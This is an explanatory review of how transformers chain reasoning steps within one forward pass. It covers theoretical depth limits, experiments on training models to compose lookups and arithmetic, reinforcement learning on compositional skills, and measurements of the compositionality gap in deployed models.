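These networks do almost no explicit search during play, but their training depends heavily on it. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer learned from Stockfish's evaluations, and Leela's policy network learned to match the results of searches run by an earlier version. Both networks store some of what those searches found in their weights, so it is more accurate to say that they compress search than that they avoid it. Some information is lost in the compression, since the networks are rated several hundred points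 below the engines that search.

There is good evidence that Leela also relearned part of the process, since it represents later moves and sometimes alternative lines. It is not known whether the transformer trained on Stockfish's labels did the same. Jenner and colleagues suggest that it may look ahead internally, since it resembles Leela in design and strength, but they didn't test it. Ruoss and colleagues found that among small networks with equal numbers of parameters, those with 8 or more layers solved about 80% of puzzles and those with 2 or 4 layers solved 55% or less. Look-ahead would need several layers, but so would many other calculations. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* reports that Maia, a network that imitates human players of different strengths, processes knight forks in deeper layers as its skill setting rises. This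 result is also ambiguous, because a fork is a pattern on the current board, which a network could recognize without looking ahead.

Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve a newer Leela network by having it play against itself, with no search in either training or play. After about 2,000 training steps, its score on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength stayed about the same or rose slightly. The newly solved puzzles were mostly ones where the network had already ranked the right move second or third. None were puzzles where the original network had given the right move a probability below about 5%. The training mainly reordered moves that the network had already learned to consider from earlier searches, though a longer run might achieve more.

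None of these results shows how strong a chess network could become with no search anywhere in its training. Ruoss and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model not directly trained by a chess engine, and it reached a rating of 1755 against other programs. But it presumably learned from records of games by people who were looking ahead.

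## What theory says about chaining steps in one forward pass

In chess, Ruoss and colleagues' networks with 8 or more layers solved far more puzzles than equally large networks with 2 or 4. Depth might matter because a transformer layer works on all positions at once, so a step that needs the result of another step usually has to happen in a later layer. A model with 32 layers has room for only a few dozen such steps before it produces a token, however long the prompt is. This limit is less restrictive than it would otherwise be, because a calculation that people do one step at a time can often be reorganised to need fewer steps in sequence.

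### Eight swaps in three rounds

Suppose someone hides a ball under the first of five cups, then swaps the cups in these pairs of places, in order: 1-2, 2-4, 3-5, 4-5, 1-3, 2-5, 2-3 and 1-4. The obvious method is to follow the ball, which is in places 2, 4, 4, 5, 5, 2, 3 and 3 after the successive swaps. A network that used one layer per swap would need eight layers for this sequence and a thousand for a thousand swaps.

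The alternative is to merge neighbouring swaps before working out where the ball is. Each row of this table shows where a ball would end up from each of the five places:

| Round | Swaps merged | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 | From 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1–2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 3–4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 | 5–6 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 7–8 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
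| 2 | 1–4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 5–8 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1–8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The first two swaps take a ball from place 1 to place 4, and the next two take it from 4 to 5, so the row for swaps 1–4 begins with a 5. The last row takes the ball from 1 to 3, which matches the step-by-step answer. Merges in the same round don't depend on each other, so one layer can do them all. A thousand swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. However, the network has to do more work in total, because it keeps track of five starting places instead of one.

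Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that transformers can do this for any finite-state automaton. This is a machine with a fixed set of states whose next state depends only on its present state and the next input:

$$q_t=\delta(q_{t-1},\sigma_t)$$

In the cup game, the state $q_t$ is the ball's position and the input $\sigma_t$ is a swap. For $T$ inputs, the layer count only has to grow in proportion to $\log T$, and the MLP width in proportion to the square of the number of states.

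Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than $T$. These shortcuts give the same answer as the step-by-step method on every input, unlike shortcuts in the usual sense, such as relying on a telltale pattern in a multiple-choice test, which fail when the pattern is missing.

Carrying in addition is also an automaton, with two states (carry or no carry). A column whose digits total 10 or more produces a carry, one that totals 8 or less prevents it, and one that totals 9 passes on any incoming carry. A network can merge these three rules the way it merges swaps. Yan's probes could read the carries for several columns of a sum at about the same layer of Llama, which is evidence against the school method. An exact parallel method would also produce the carries together, so this isn't evidence against an exact algorithm.

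Merging is less helpful in Othello because the state is the whole board, and 64 squares with three possible contents each have about $10^{30}$ combinations. A game of 60 moves would need only six rounds, which fits into OthelloGPT's eight layers, but the MLPs would have to be as wide as the square of that number of combinations. No real network is that wide, so OthelloGPT must use something else, and approximate rules that correct each other's errors may be the best available substitute.

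### When even a constant number of layers is enough

A transformer can simulate some automata without needing more layers as the input gets longer. A single layer is enough to determine whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. Its attention averages over the whole string, which gives the number of 1s, and its MLP then computes whether that number is even. Two layers are enough to track a walker on a line with a wall at each end.

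More generally, Liu and colleagues proved that a constant number of layers is enough for every solvable automaton. Solvability is a property from the theory of permutations, and the cup game has it with four cups but not with five. The proof doesn't make the four-cup solution practical, because the MLP width in the general construction grows doubly exponentially with the number of states.

If a standard conjecture about circuits is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and reasonable limits on width and numerical precision can track a ball hidden under one of five cups through arbitrarily many swaps.

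That conjecture concerns how much shallow circuits can compute. A threshold gate checks whether the number of its inputs that are 1 reaches a fixed value. The class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems that constant-depth circuits of these gates can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length $n$. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, assuming that the numbers inside the transformer have about $\log n$ bits of precision and that its MLPs need little memory. Roughly, this is because a constant-depth circuit can do the arithmetic in one layer, and stacking a fixed number of these circuits keeps the depth constant.

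The merging method for five cups needs only ordinary two-input gates, but its depth grows with $\log n$. This places the game in $\mathsf{NC}^1$, a class that contains $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and that most complexity theorists believe is larger. If it is larger, the five-cup game lies outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$.

Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer has similar limits. Developers accept these limits because parallelism makes it practical to train on huge amounts of text.

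None of this rules out arithmetic by a transformer in one forward pass. Circuit theorists have known for decades that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ includes the addition and multiplication of two numbers of any length. So the circuit bound can't explain why the models that Deng and colleagues trained got the middle digits of products wrong.

### Two lookups in one layer

Questions with only two steps can also cause trouble. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, imagined a prompt that lists the mothers of $n$ people and then the professions of $n$ people, and asks for the profession of John's mother. This composes two functions, since the answer to the first lookup (Helen, say) is the input to the second. They proved that a single attention layer can't always answer correctly if

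$$H(d+1)p<n\log_2 n$$

where $H$ is the number of heads, $d$ is how many numbers each head outputs, and $p$ is the precision in bits.

The proof treats the layer as communication between people who each hold part of the prompt. Faye has the list of professions, and Xavier has the question and must give the answer. To make Xavier's task easier, a third person tells him that John's mother is Helen. A head's output is a weighted average over the prompt, so Faye contributes $d$ sums to the numerator and one to the denominator. With $H$ heads and $p$ bits per sum, she sends Xavier $H(d+1)p$ bits in total.

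But Faye has to calculate these sums without knowing that the question is about Helen. The weights depend on what the question's position already holds, which is John's name, so Faye's message would have to describe the whole list. If there are $n$ possible professions, there are $n^n$ possible lists, and it takes $n\log_2 n$ bits to tell them apart. With fewer bits, at least two lists produce the same message, and Xavier will sometimes be wrong about a person whose profession differs between them.

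For example, a layer with 32 heads that each output 128 numbers at 16-bit precision can pass on 66,048 bits. This is too few bits once there are about 5,300 names. With 10,000 names and randomly chosen lists, the theorem implies an error rate of at least 17%.

The first lookup hardly matters to the proof, since Xavier is given its result. Peng and colleagues point out that the argument also covers a prompt that lists many birthplaces and ends "where was Einstein born?", if the answer has to appear at the last token. That position doesn't yet hold Einstein's name when the layer starts. So the limit is that a layer can't retrieve something with a key that only arrives during that layer. A second layer removes this obstacle, because the first can deliver the key and the second can use it. Peng and colleagues describe composition as an inherent weakness of transformers, which is a much broader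 claim than a theorem about one layer can support, though they acknowledge that the result doesn't hold for multiple layers.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended this type of argument to any constant number of layers, $L$. Their task has $L$ lookups, and most of them need both the previous result and a detail from the question:

$$i_{\ell+1}=z_{\ell+1}(w_\ell,\,i_\ell)$$

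Here $z_{\ell+1}$ is a lookup table, $i_\ell$ is the previous result and $w_\ell$ is the detail. The prompt gives the tables first and the question last. In a decoder-only transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the positions that hold the tables can't use the question to merge lookups. The last positions have to do the lookups in order.

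Chen and colleagues proved that $L$ layers can't do this task unless the model's size grows as a power of the prompt length, but a far smaller model can do it with $L+1$ layers. If attention runs in both directions, a number of layers proportional to $\log L$ is enough. Putting the question before the tables should also allow merging, so the order of a prompt can affect how many layers a task needs.

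More recent work studies changes to the attention mechanism. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) introduces a method for proving limits on standard attention and a new kind of attention designed to overcome them. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) compares how much intermediate text different designs need. Its lower bound is for standard attention, but its upper bound is for a hybrid that uses a restricted form of gated attention, so the designs compared differ in more than one way.

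### Why written steps lift the limit

If a model writes down the ball's place after every swap, each forward pass only has to apply one swap to a number already in the text. The written number goes back in at the first layer, so the next step can use every layer again. With $L$ layers and $k$ written tokens, a chain of dependent operations can be roughly $L\times k$ layers long. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem explicitly excludes models that read their own output.

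Chen and colleagues note that earlier work proved a transformer with written steps can carry out any polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a power of the input length. Their own theorem is the first to prove, without relying on unproved conjectures, that written steps make a task easier. A one-layer transformer that writes down $L$ intermediate results can do the lookup task that defeats $L$ layers without them. But Peng and colleagues proved that for long enough chains of lookups, a single layer needs a number of written steps that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{n/(Hdp)}$.

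Even a model with almost no network can solve more problems if it writes out intermediate steps. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) studies linear predictors, which score each possible next token by adding up separate contributions from the tokens so far. Such a predictor can't tell in one step whether exactly one of two bits $a$ and $b$ is 1, but it can in two. It first writes $c=1$ if $a+b\ge 2$ and $c=0$ otherwise, then answers yes if $a+b-2c\ge 1$. Each step is a weighted sum followed by a choice, and the second sum can include $c$ because $c$ is now part of the text.

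Malach proved that a linear predictor can carry out any calculation that a circuit of $T$ threshold gates can, by writing $T$ tokens, one per gate. Since circuits can imitate any computer program for a given input length and running time, linear predictors can too. The theorem uses separate weights for each position in the text, and the predictor learns the calculation from examples that spell out the intermediate steps.

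Intermediate steps also make learning easier. A standard problem is to determine whether an unknown subset of $n$ bits contains an odd number of 1s. Methods like gradient descent, which is used to train neural networks, need exponentially many training steps to learn this from the answers alone. If each training example includes about $\log n$ intermediate tokens, a linear predictor can learn it efficiently.

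Malach also trained a small network without attention to multiply four-digit numbers by writing out the working. It got 96.9% of new problems exactly right, compared with 5.3% for GPT-4 in an earlier test. The network had special tokens for pairs such as "3×5", so it could look up each small product.

Malach's linear predictor is a pure bag of heuristics, because each token adds to the scores independently of the others. It can carry out any algorithm when run repeatedly on its own output. So even if every forward pass of a language model were a bag of heuristics, the model could still follow an algorithm in its chain of thought.

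### Conjectures, sizes and training

Some of the limits are proved outright and others depend on conjectures:

| Result | Source | Unproved assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed-depth transformers solve only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ | Merrill and Sabharwal | None |
| They can't solve every system of linear equations | Merrill and Sabharwal | $\mathsf{TC}^0\neq\mathsf{P}$ |
| They can't always tell whether permitted steps lead from one point to another | Peng and colleagues | $\mathsf{L}\neq\mathsf{NL}$ |
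| One layer can't compose two large functions | Peng and colleagues | None |
| $L$ layers can't do $L$ lookups when the question comes last | Chen and colleagues | None |
| Every finite-state automaton has a shortcut of logarithmic depth | Liu and colleagues | None |
| The five-cup game has no shortcut of constant depth | Liu and colleagues | $\mathsf{TC}^0\neq\mathsf{NC}^1$ |
| Linear predictors with written steps can compute anything a program can | Malach | None |

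$\mathsf{P}$ is the class of problems that can be solved in polynomial time. $\mathsf{L}$ contains the problems a program can solve with memory proportional to $\log n$, where $n$ is the input length, and $\mathsf{NL}$ contains those it could solve with the same memory if it always guessed correctly. A program can simulate a transformer with only this much memory by recomputing the lower layers' outputs whenever it needs them.

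These conjectures are widely believed but could still be false. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the exponential-time hypothesis is false, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Researchers had derived many hardness results from that hypothesis, though none of the results in the table depend on it.

The assumptions in the table are still open. In November, Anthropic released a proof of $\mathsf{VP}\neq\mathsf{VNP}$, a major conjecture about circuits that add and multiply. But according to Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a proof that random choices don't help programs with logarithmic memory, but this doesn't settle whether $\mathsf{L}$ equals $\mathsf{NL}$.

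Even the unconditional limits say little about models of realistic size. The circuit bounds apply only to large enough inputs, and the theorems don't specify how large. Chen and colleagues do give a figure, which is that their theorem applies when

$$Hdp\le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

With the 32 heads from the earlier example, $Hdp$ is 65,536. For the theorem to apply to one layer, the prompt would need to be at least $2^{256}$ (about $10^{77}$) tokens long, and for two layers, at least $2^{4096}$.

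Peng and colleagues argue that the difficulties such theorems predict often begin at modest sizes, and they give examples of language models failing small composition questions. But a model with dozens of layers has more than enough depth for two lookups in a short list, so its failures on such questions must have another cause, such as what it learned in training.

A proof that suitable weights exist also doesn't show that training will find them. Liu and colleagues tested this by training transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs got more than 99% right on new sequences of the same kind. In a task much like the five-cup game, where the training data revealed the position of only one object, the best accuracy was 99.6%. Merging 100 swaps takes seven rounds, so these networks had enough layers to do it,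 though the researchers don't claim that the networks used this method.

However, networks that had learned to tell odd from even numbers of 1s became less accurate when the share of 1s changed or the sequences got longer. According to Liu and colleagues, the networks count the 1s and have memorised which counts are even, so they fail on counts that were rare in training. Transformers trained to write out intermediate states and attend more to recent tokens stayed perfectly accurate in both tests.

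## Training experiments on combining steps

The networks that Liu and colleagues trained on parity had enough layers to compute it exactly, but they memorised which counts were even. To find out when training produces a general procedure, researchers control which problems a model is trained on and test it on combinations they left out. Much of this work responds to a study from early 2023, when GPT-4 was new.

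### Problems drawn as graphs

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, represented each problem as a computation graph. Each node is a value, with arrows coming from the values used to calculate it. For 7 × 49, one node is 7 × 9 = 63, which gives a 3 to write down and a 6 to carry. Another is 7 × 4 = 28. Adding the carried 6 makes 34, which is put before the 3 to give 343. The depth of the graph is the length of its longest chain of steps.

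The experiments used three tasks. The first was multiplying numbers with up to five digits. The second was a logic puzzle in which clues such as "the cat lover lives in the red house" determine who lives where. In the third, the model had to choose numbers from a list to get the largest total without choosing two that are next to each other. For the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the best choice is 3 and 5. The standard solution uses dynamic programming, which means solving small versions of a problem and reusing the results. It works backwards through the list, storing the best total available from each position to the end (2, 5, 5, 7 and finally 8).

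With no training on the task, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit products right and ChatGPT got 55%. On all three tasks, accuracy fell to nearly zero as the problems grew. Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1.8 million products, 142,000 lists of up to five numbers, and 41,000 puzzles with at most four houses and four attributes. GPT-3 solved almost all new problems of the sizes it had been trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Training it on fully worked solutions led to the same drop. The way GPT-3 splits numbers into tokens doesn't seem to be the reason, because a smaller model trained from scratch with one token per digit also failed.

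To explain the successes, Dziri and colleagues checked how often each partial calculation in GPT-3's working appeared in its training data. Those behind correct answers appeared much more often than those behind wrong ones. The researchers concluded that models match pieces of graphs they have seen instead of learning to solve the problem systematically. The evidence is only a correlation, and familiarity is hard to separate from difficulty. A multiplication problem with small digits and few carries uses common partial calculations, but it would also be easier for a model with a general, unreliable method.

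The worked solutions provide better evidence. GPT-3 was trained on worked solutions to multiplication problems, but none of them multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number. On problems of that size, 82.3% of its correct answers followed working that contained a mistake. The model can't have derived all of these answers from the steps it wrote.

### How errors compound

Dziri and colleagues also argued that long problems defeat these models even when single steps are easy. If each step goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, the chance that all $n$ steps are right is

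$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model that is 99% accurate on each step finishes 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. But the table also shows that a model with a tenth of the error rate can complete a chain ten times as long about as often.

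The usual reply is that a model can check its work and correct it. Dziri and colleagues' own mathematics has room for this, since their result for repeated steps includes a probability $c$ of getting back on track after a mistake. If $s_n$ is the chance of having the right value after step $n$, then in simplified form

$$s_n=(1-\varepsilon)\,s_{n-1}+c\,(1-s_{n-1})$$

and over many steps this settles at $c/(c+\varepsilon)$. They assumed that $c$ is tiny, because a model that continues from a wrong value will reach the right one only by luck. That is reasonable for a model that never looks back. If a model with a 1% error rate has a 10% chance at each step of repairing an earlier mistake, it ends up with the right value 91% of the time, however long the chain is. If the chance is 50%, the figure is 98%.

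Compounding errors are a strong argument against long chains of reasoning without checks, but only a weak one against reasoning in general. How much checking helps depends on whether the model can recognise its mistakes and how often it changes a step that was right.

### Why ordinary training misses the middle digits

GPT-3's failures don't show whether the network was incapable of a general method or training failed to find one. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* separates these explanations by training the same small network in different ways. The network has two layers with four attention heads each, and the researchers trained it from scratch on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, about one in a thousand such products.

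When the training examples contained only questions and answers, the two-layer network got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of the complete answers. It learned the outer digits but never learned four in the middle. A 12-layer network did no better. With implicit chain of thought, which gradually removes the written working from the training examples, the two-layer network got all 1,000 new products right.

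Every digit of a product depends on a running total. If the digits of the two numbers are $a_i$ and $b_j$, counted from the right and starting at zero, the total at position $k$ is

$$\hat c_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_ib_j+r_{k-1}$$

where $r_{k-1}$ is the carry. The last digit of $\hat c_k$ is the digit to write, and the rest is the next carry. For 48 × 39, the totals are 72, 67, 18 and 1, which give 1872. Probes could estimate these totals far more accurately from the successful network than from the failed one. In the successful network, first-layer heads attend to pairs of digits and store information about their products at various positions. The second layer then collects the pairs it needs.

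The researchers tested this explanation by going back to ordinary training, without written steps, and adding one objective. Some second-layer heads had to predict the running total at each position in the answer. Accuracy rose from about 1% to 99%. This is strong evidence that two layers and 80,800 examples were enough, and that the network had been stuck because ordinary training did too little to help it connect distant digits. The remedy has limited use, though, because someone has to know the right intermediate quantity in advance.

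*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the distances come from writing the digits in a single line. If the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication uses only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. The two explanations are compatible, because the grid and the extra objective both help a network bring together the products it needs.

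### Training long after the examples are learned

A model can work out a multiplication using only the digits in the prompt, but other questions require it to combine facts stored in its weights. For example, to complete "Barack's wife was born in", it has to retrieve Michelle and then her year of birth.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, generated 40,000 random facts about 2,000 invented entities. They trained an 8-layer transformer on all the facts and on a large share of the two-step questions that follow from them, with only the final answer given. They kept some of the two-step questions for testing. During training, the model saw 5% of the facts only individually, never as part of a two-step question.

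After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned over 99% of its examples, but it had never got more than 9.2% of the test questions right. With about 50 times as much training, it got nearly all of them right. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Wang and colleagues explain the delay by counting what the network has to store. At first it mostly links each question directly to its answer, which takes about 270,000 entries on top of the 40,000 facts. A circuit that looks up one fact and then another needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 entries. Training penalises large weights, so over time it favours the circuit, which stores less. If this is right, the proportion of two-step questions should matter more than the amount of data, and it did. Adding entities while keeping the proportion fixed did not change the pattern. With 18 two-step questions per fact,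 the model reached 96.7% on the test questions before it had finished learning its training examples.

Even after 2 million training steps, the model could not answer two-step questions that relied on the facts Wang and colleagues had set aside. By patching activations, they found that the lower layers retrieve the first fact and the upper layers retrieve the second from a separate copy of the facts. Training stores a fact in the upper layers only if some question uses it as the second step. The model has therefore learned a general procedure, but its upper layers lack the facts that were set aside.

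The model did not have this problem with questions that compare two entities, such as which of two people is older. It can look up both ages at the same time in the same lower layers, so it used the set-aside facts as well as the others.

Dziri and colleagues tried to make GPT-3 grok multiplication. They spent $50,000 on training it for 60 passes through the questions and answers, and saw no improvement on larger products. But those products were outside the range of the training data, where long training didn't help in Wang and colleagues' experiments either.

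### Two facts in a full-sized language model

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on invented facts in ordinary English, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 pairs of facts, the training data also included the two-step question, such as "Where was Russ's spouse born?" For another 243 pairs, it included only the separate facts.

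The models learned the separate facts and could usually combine new pairs if they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

Balesni and colleagues tried two remedies on Llama 3 8B, and neither helped. They trained lower layers on the first facts and higher layers on the second facts, so that the model would store them in the right order. They also added an objective that rewarded the model for representing the intermediate person, Hay, partway through the network. The model met this objective on its training questions but not on new ones.

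Balesni and colleagues found that a model combined two facts better than chance when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It also succeeded when only one of the facts was invented. For example, they trained the model on the invented fact that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked for the release year of her favourite language. Across 17 sets of facts, the model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the two-step questions without writing out any intermediate steps. It can't have memorised those answers, because the people don't exist. This shows that a language model can combine two separately learned facts in one forward pass, though it often fails even when it can recall both.

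Balesni and colleagues don't know why one real fact makes such a difference. They suggest that a model that has learned to output "Hay" may not represent Hay in a form it can use to look up another fact. The model may not have this problem with Scala, which has appeared both as an answer and as the subject of other facts in a huge amount of text. The training mixture may also matter. Each intermediate person appeared in two facts and at most one two-step question, a much lower ratio of two-step questions to facts than the one that worked for Wang and colleagues.

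### One adding module with two ways in

Combining steps is easier when the second step happens in the same place in the network, no matter how it gets its input. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on problems such as "c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19=?", where the answer is 36. Sums wrap around to zero at 59. They left about 30% of the possible pairs of numbers out of training in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, c + 3 was also missing whenever c was 1. They also kept certain variables off one side of the plus sign during training. The network correctly answered 99.4% of problems with the missing pairs and 99.6% of those with variables in new positions.

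In the first layer, the model copies each variable's name to the position of its assigned number, and copies the names used in the sum to the final position. In the second layer, the final position attends to the numbers with matching names, and the MLP adds them using Fourier features. If the sum contains plain numbers instead of variables, the same MLP receives nearly the same input. When Exoo and colleagues bypassed the lookup and gave the MLP the two numbers directly, it added 99.94% of all pairs correctly.

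The network learned to add first, then to look up variables, and only much later to handle one variable in a position it had never seen. Variety in the training data mattered here too, since the network needed about a quarter of all number pairs to learn addition in general, and at least one sum with two variables for every five with none.

Wang and colleagues' model needs facts stored in two places because it does one lookup after another. The task in *Assign and Add* avoids this obstacle because the lookup passes numbers to the adding module, so the network needs only one such module. Llama-3.1-8B seems to do something similar when it uses the same neurons in layer 18 for plain sums and for calculations with months.

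### Reinforcement learning on skills a model already has

These experiments train models to reproduce given answers. Developers also train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several attempts at a problem and training makes the successful ones more likely. This may teach a model to combine skills, or it may only make the model use existing combinations more reliably.

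Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught models separate operations on strings of text and found that reinforcement learning could then teach them to apply one operation to the result of another. Their blog post of the same title describes the sceptical argument they were responding to: the gap between models before and after reinforcement learning shrinks when researchers allow more attempts per problem, which suggests that the original model could already find the answers.

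*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* tests this argument directly with a model whose entire training data is known. After reinforcement learning with only a right-or-wrong reward, the model solved new problems that it had rarely solved before, even when given far more attempts. This result is hard to explain if the model only learned to use an existing ability more reliably.

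Other experiments found much less transfer. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning made models good at separate mathematical skills, but in almost all cases the models still failed on problems that needed two of those skills together. *Select and Improve* (2026) chained together small algebra problems so that each result fed into the next. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five if the earlier training examples had included chains of two. It brought no improvement if those examples had included no chains, even though the model could solve the separate parts. The paper acknowledges that this finding is in tension with the result from Yuan and colleagues.

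Part of the disagreement may stem from differences in how often models succeed before reinforcement learning begins. A model that is right once in a thousand attempts, and gets 16 attempts at each problem, will have a success to learn from on only 1.6% of problems. A result in *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) fits this explanation. On chains of four string operations, reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy. A short period of training on examples of combined operations brought the model to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, with half as much training in total.

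The tasks a model practises also matter. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on either single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, or sequences of operations. Training on sequences improved performance on both kinds of task. Training on single operations barely helped with sequences, particularly those that mixed insertions with deletions. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports the same asymmetry. He, Li and colleagues attribute it to compounding errors and to long sequences producing intermediate states that never occur when training on single operations.

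They also compared reinforcement learning with training on correct worked solutions. Both methods did well on problems of familiar sizes, but the model trained on worked solutions got much worse on longer ones, as GPT-3 had in 2023. The model trained with reinforcement learning did better on the longer problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) suggests one reason why rewarding the final answer can be enough. If the second half of a problem needs the result of the first half, this reward also indirectly rewards getting that earlier result right.

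### What makes a procedure general

Across these experiments, the type of variety in the training data matters more than the number of examples. The data must include each step not just on its own but also where it will later be needed, such as the second fact in a question or the input to a further operation.

Longer training helps if the general solution takes less capacity to store than the memorised one and the data covers those roles. Otherwise it can fail to help, however long it continues, as happened with the facts that Wang and colleagues set aside.

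Supervising intermediate steps had opposite results in multiplication and in the questions about Russ and Hay. This is probably because a running total follows from the digits by a rule, so learning to predict it for some products helps with others. No such rule links Russ's name to his marriage to Hay, and the model apparently met the extra objective by memorising the intermediate person for each training question.

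A procedure that works on every new problem of a familiar size may still fail on larger ones. The successful multiplication network was trained and tested only on four-digit numbers. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, write that models capable of superhuman tasks are still unreliable at combining familiar steps in new ways. They used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter model on short tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. The model improved more on the long versions when it could write code to split the text and pass the pieces to fresh copies of itself than when it had to read everything itself. When the model uses code this way, software outside the network does much of the combining, and each copy handles only a problem of familiar size.

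The small-model results only partly carry over to large models. Wang and colleagues found that larger versions of their network learned faster but failed on the same questions, and GPT-4o's failure with two invented facts looks similar. Llama 3 8B partly succeeds with real facts, which shows that ordinary pretraining can supply something these experiments leave out. Nobody has measured how often pretraining text uses each fact as a second step, so we can't use the thresholds found in small networks to predict which facts a large model can combine.

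## Tests of deployed models that must answer at once

Balesni and colleagues had to train their models on invented facts before testing whether the models could combine them. Deployed models have already learned many facts, so researchers can also skip this training, ask a question that requires two of those facts, and forbid any written steps. A right answer must then come from latent reasoning, unless the model reached it without working out the intermediate step.

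### The compositionality gap

In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 models on questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic topics, each of which took two lookups, or hops. They also asked about each hop separately. This let them measure what they called the compositionality gap, which is how often a model gets the combined question wrong when it knows both facts:

$$\text{gap}=\frac{\text{questions with both facts right but the combined answer wrong}}{\text{questions with both facts right}}$$

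If a model knows both facts for 100 questions and answers 60 of them correctly, the gap is 40%. GPT-3's gap was roughly that large at every size. Larger models knew more facts but were no better at combining them.

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) found that size does narrow the gap in newer models, though slowly. They showed each model ten solved examples and then a new case, such as a book title for which it had to give the author's year of birth. On four tasks of this kind, the gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39% for the largest (405 billion). Most of that improvement came at the smaller sizes, and the instruction-tuned version of the largest model did no better than the model with 70 billion parameters. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, which could use up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning.

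### Ways around the intermediate step

Shortcuts can make the gap look smaller than it is. A model can name the capital of the country that contains the Taj Mahal without representing India, because many travel articles mention the Taj Mahal and New Delhi together. Sohee Yang and colleagues (2024) therefore left out questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training text, along with questions that a model could easily guess. When the best models knew both facts needed for a remaining question, they combined them about 80% of the time if the intermediate answer was a country but only 5% of the time if it was a year. A general procedure for chaining lookups shouldn't depend so heavily on the type of intermediate answer.

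Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for intermediate answers in Llama 3 3B. They multiplied the residual stream at each layer by the model's output matrix to see which token the model would rank highest if it had to answer at that layer. When the model had to translate a word's opposite into Spanish, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers, before the Spanish word. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never appeared, even on questions that the model got right.

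In 82% of the examples, the signal for the intermediate answer was either strong or almost absent. The model tended to skip the intermediate answer on tasks where a very simple heuristic, adding one fixed vector to the input's embedding, gave roughly the output vector for the answer ($r^2=0.65$). The model might hold the intermediate answer in a form that the output matrix can't translate, so a missing signal doesn't prove that it skipped the step, but a second decoding method gave similar results. Accuracy on a task was only weakly related to how often the intermediate answer appeared ($r^2=0.22$), so we can't infer which method a model used from its score alone.

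Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and found that it does take the intermediate step of identifying Texas. In their diagram of the computation, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates features that promote saying a capital, and these and the Texas features together promote "Austin".

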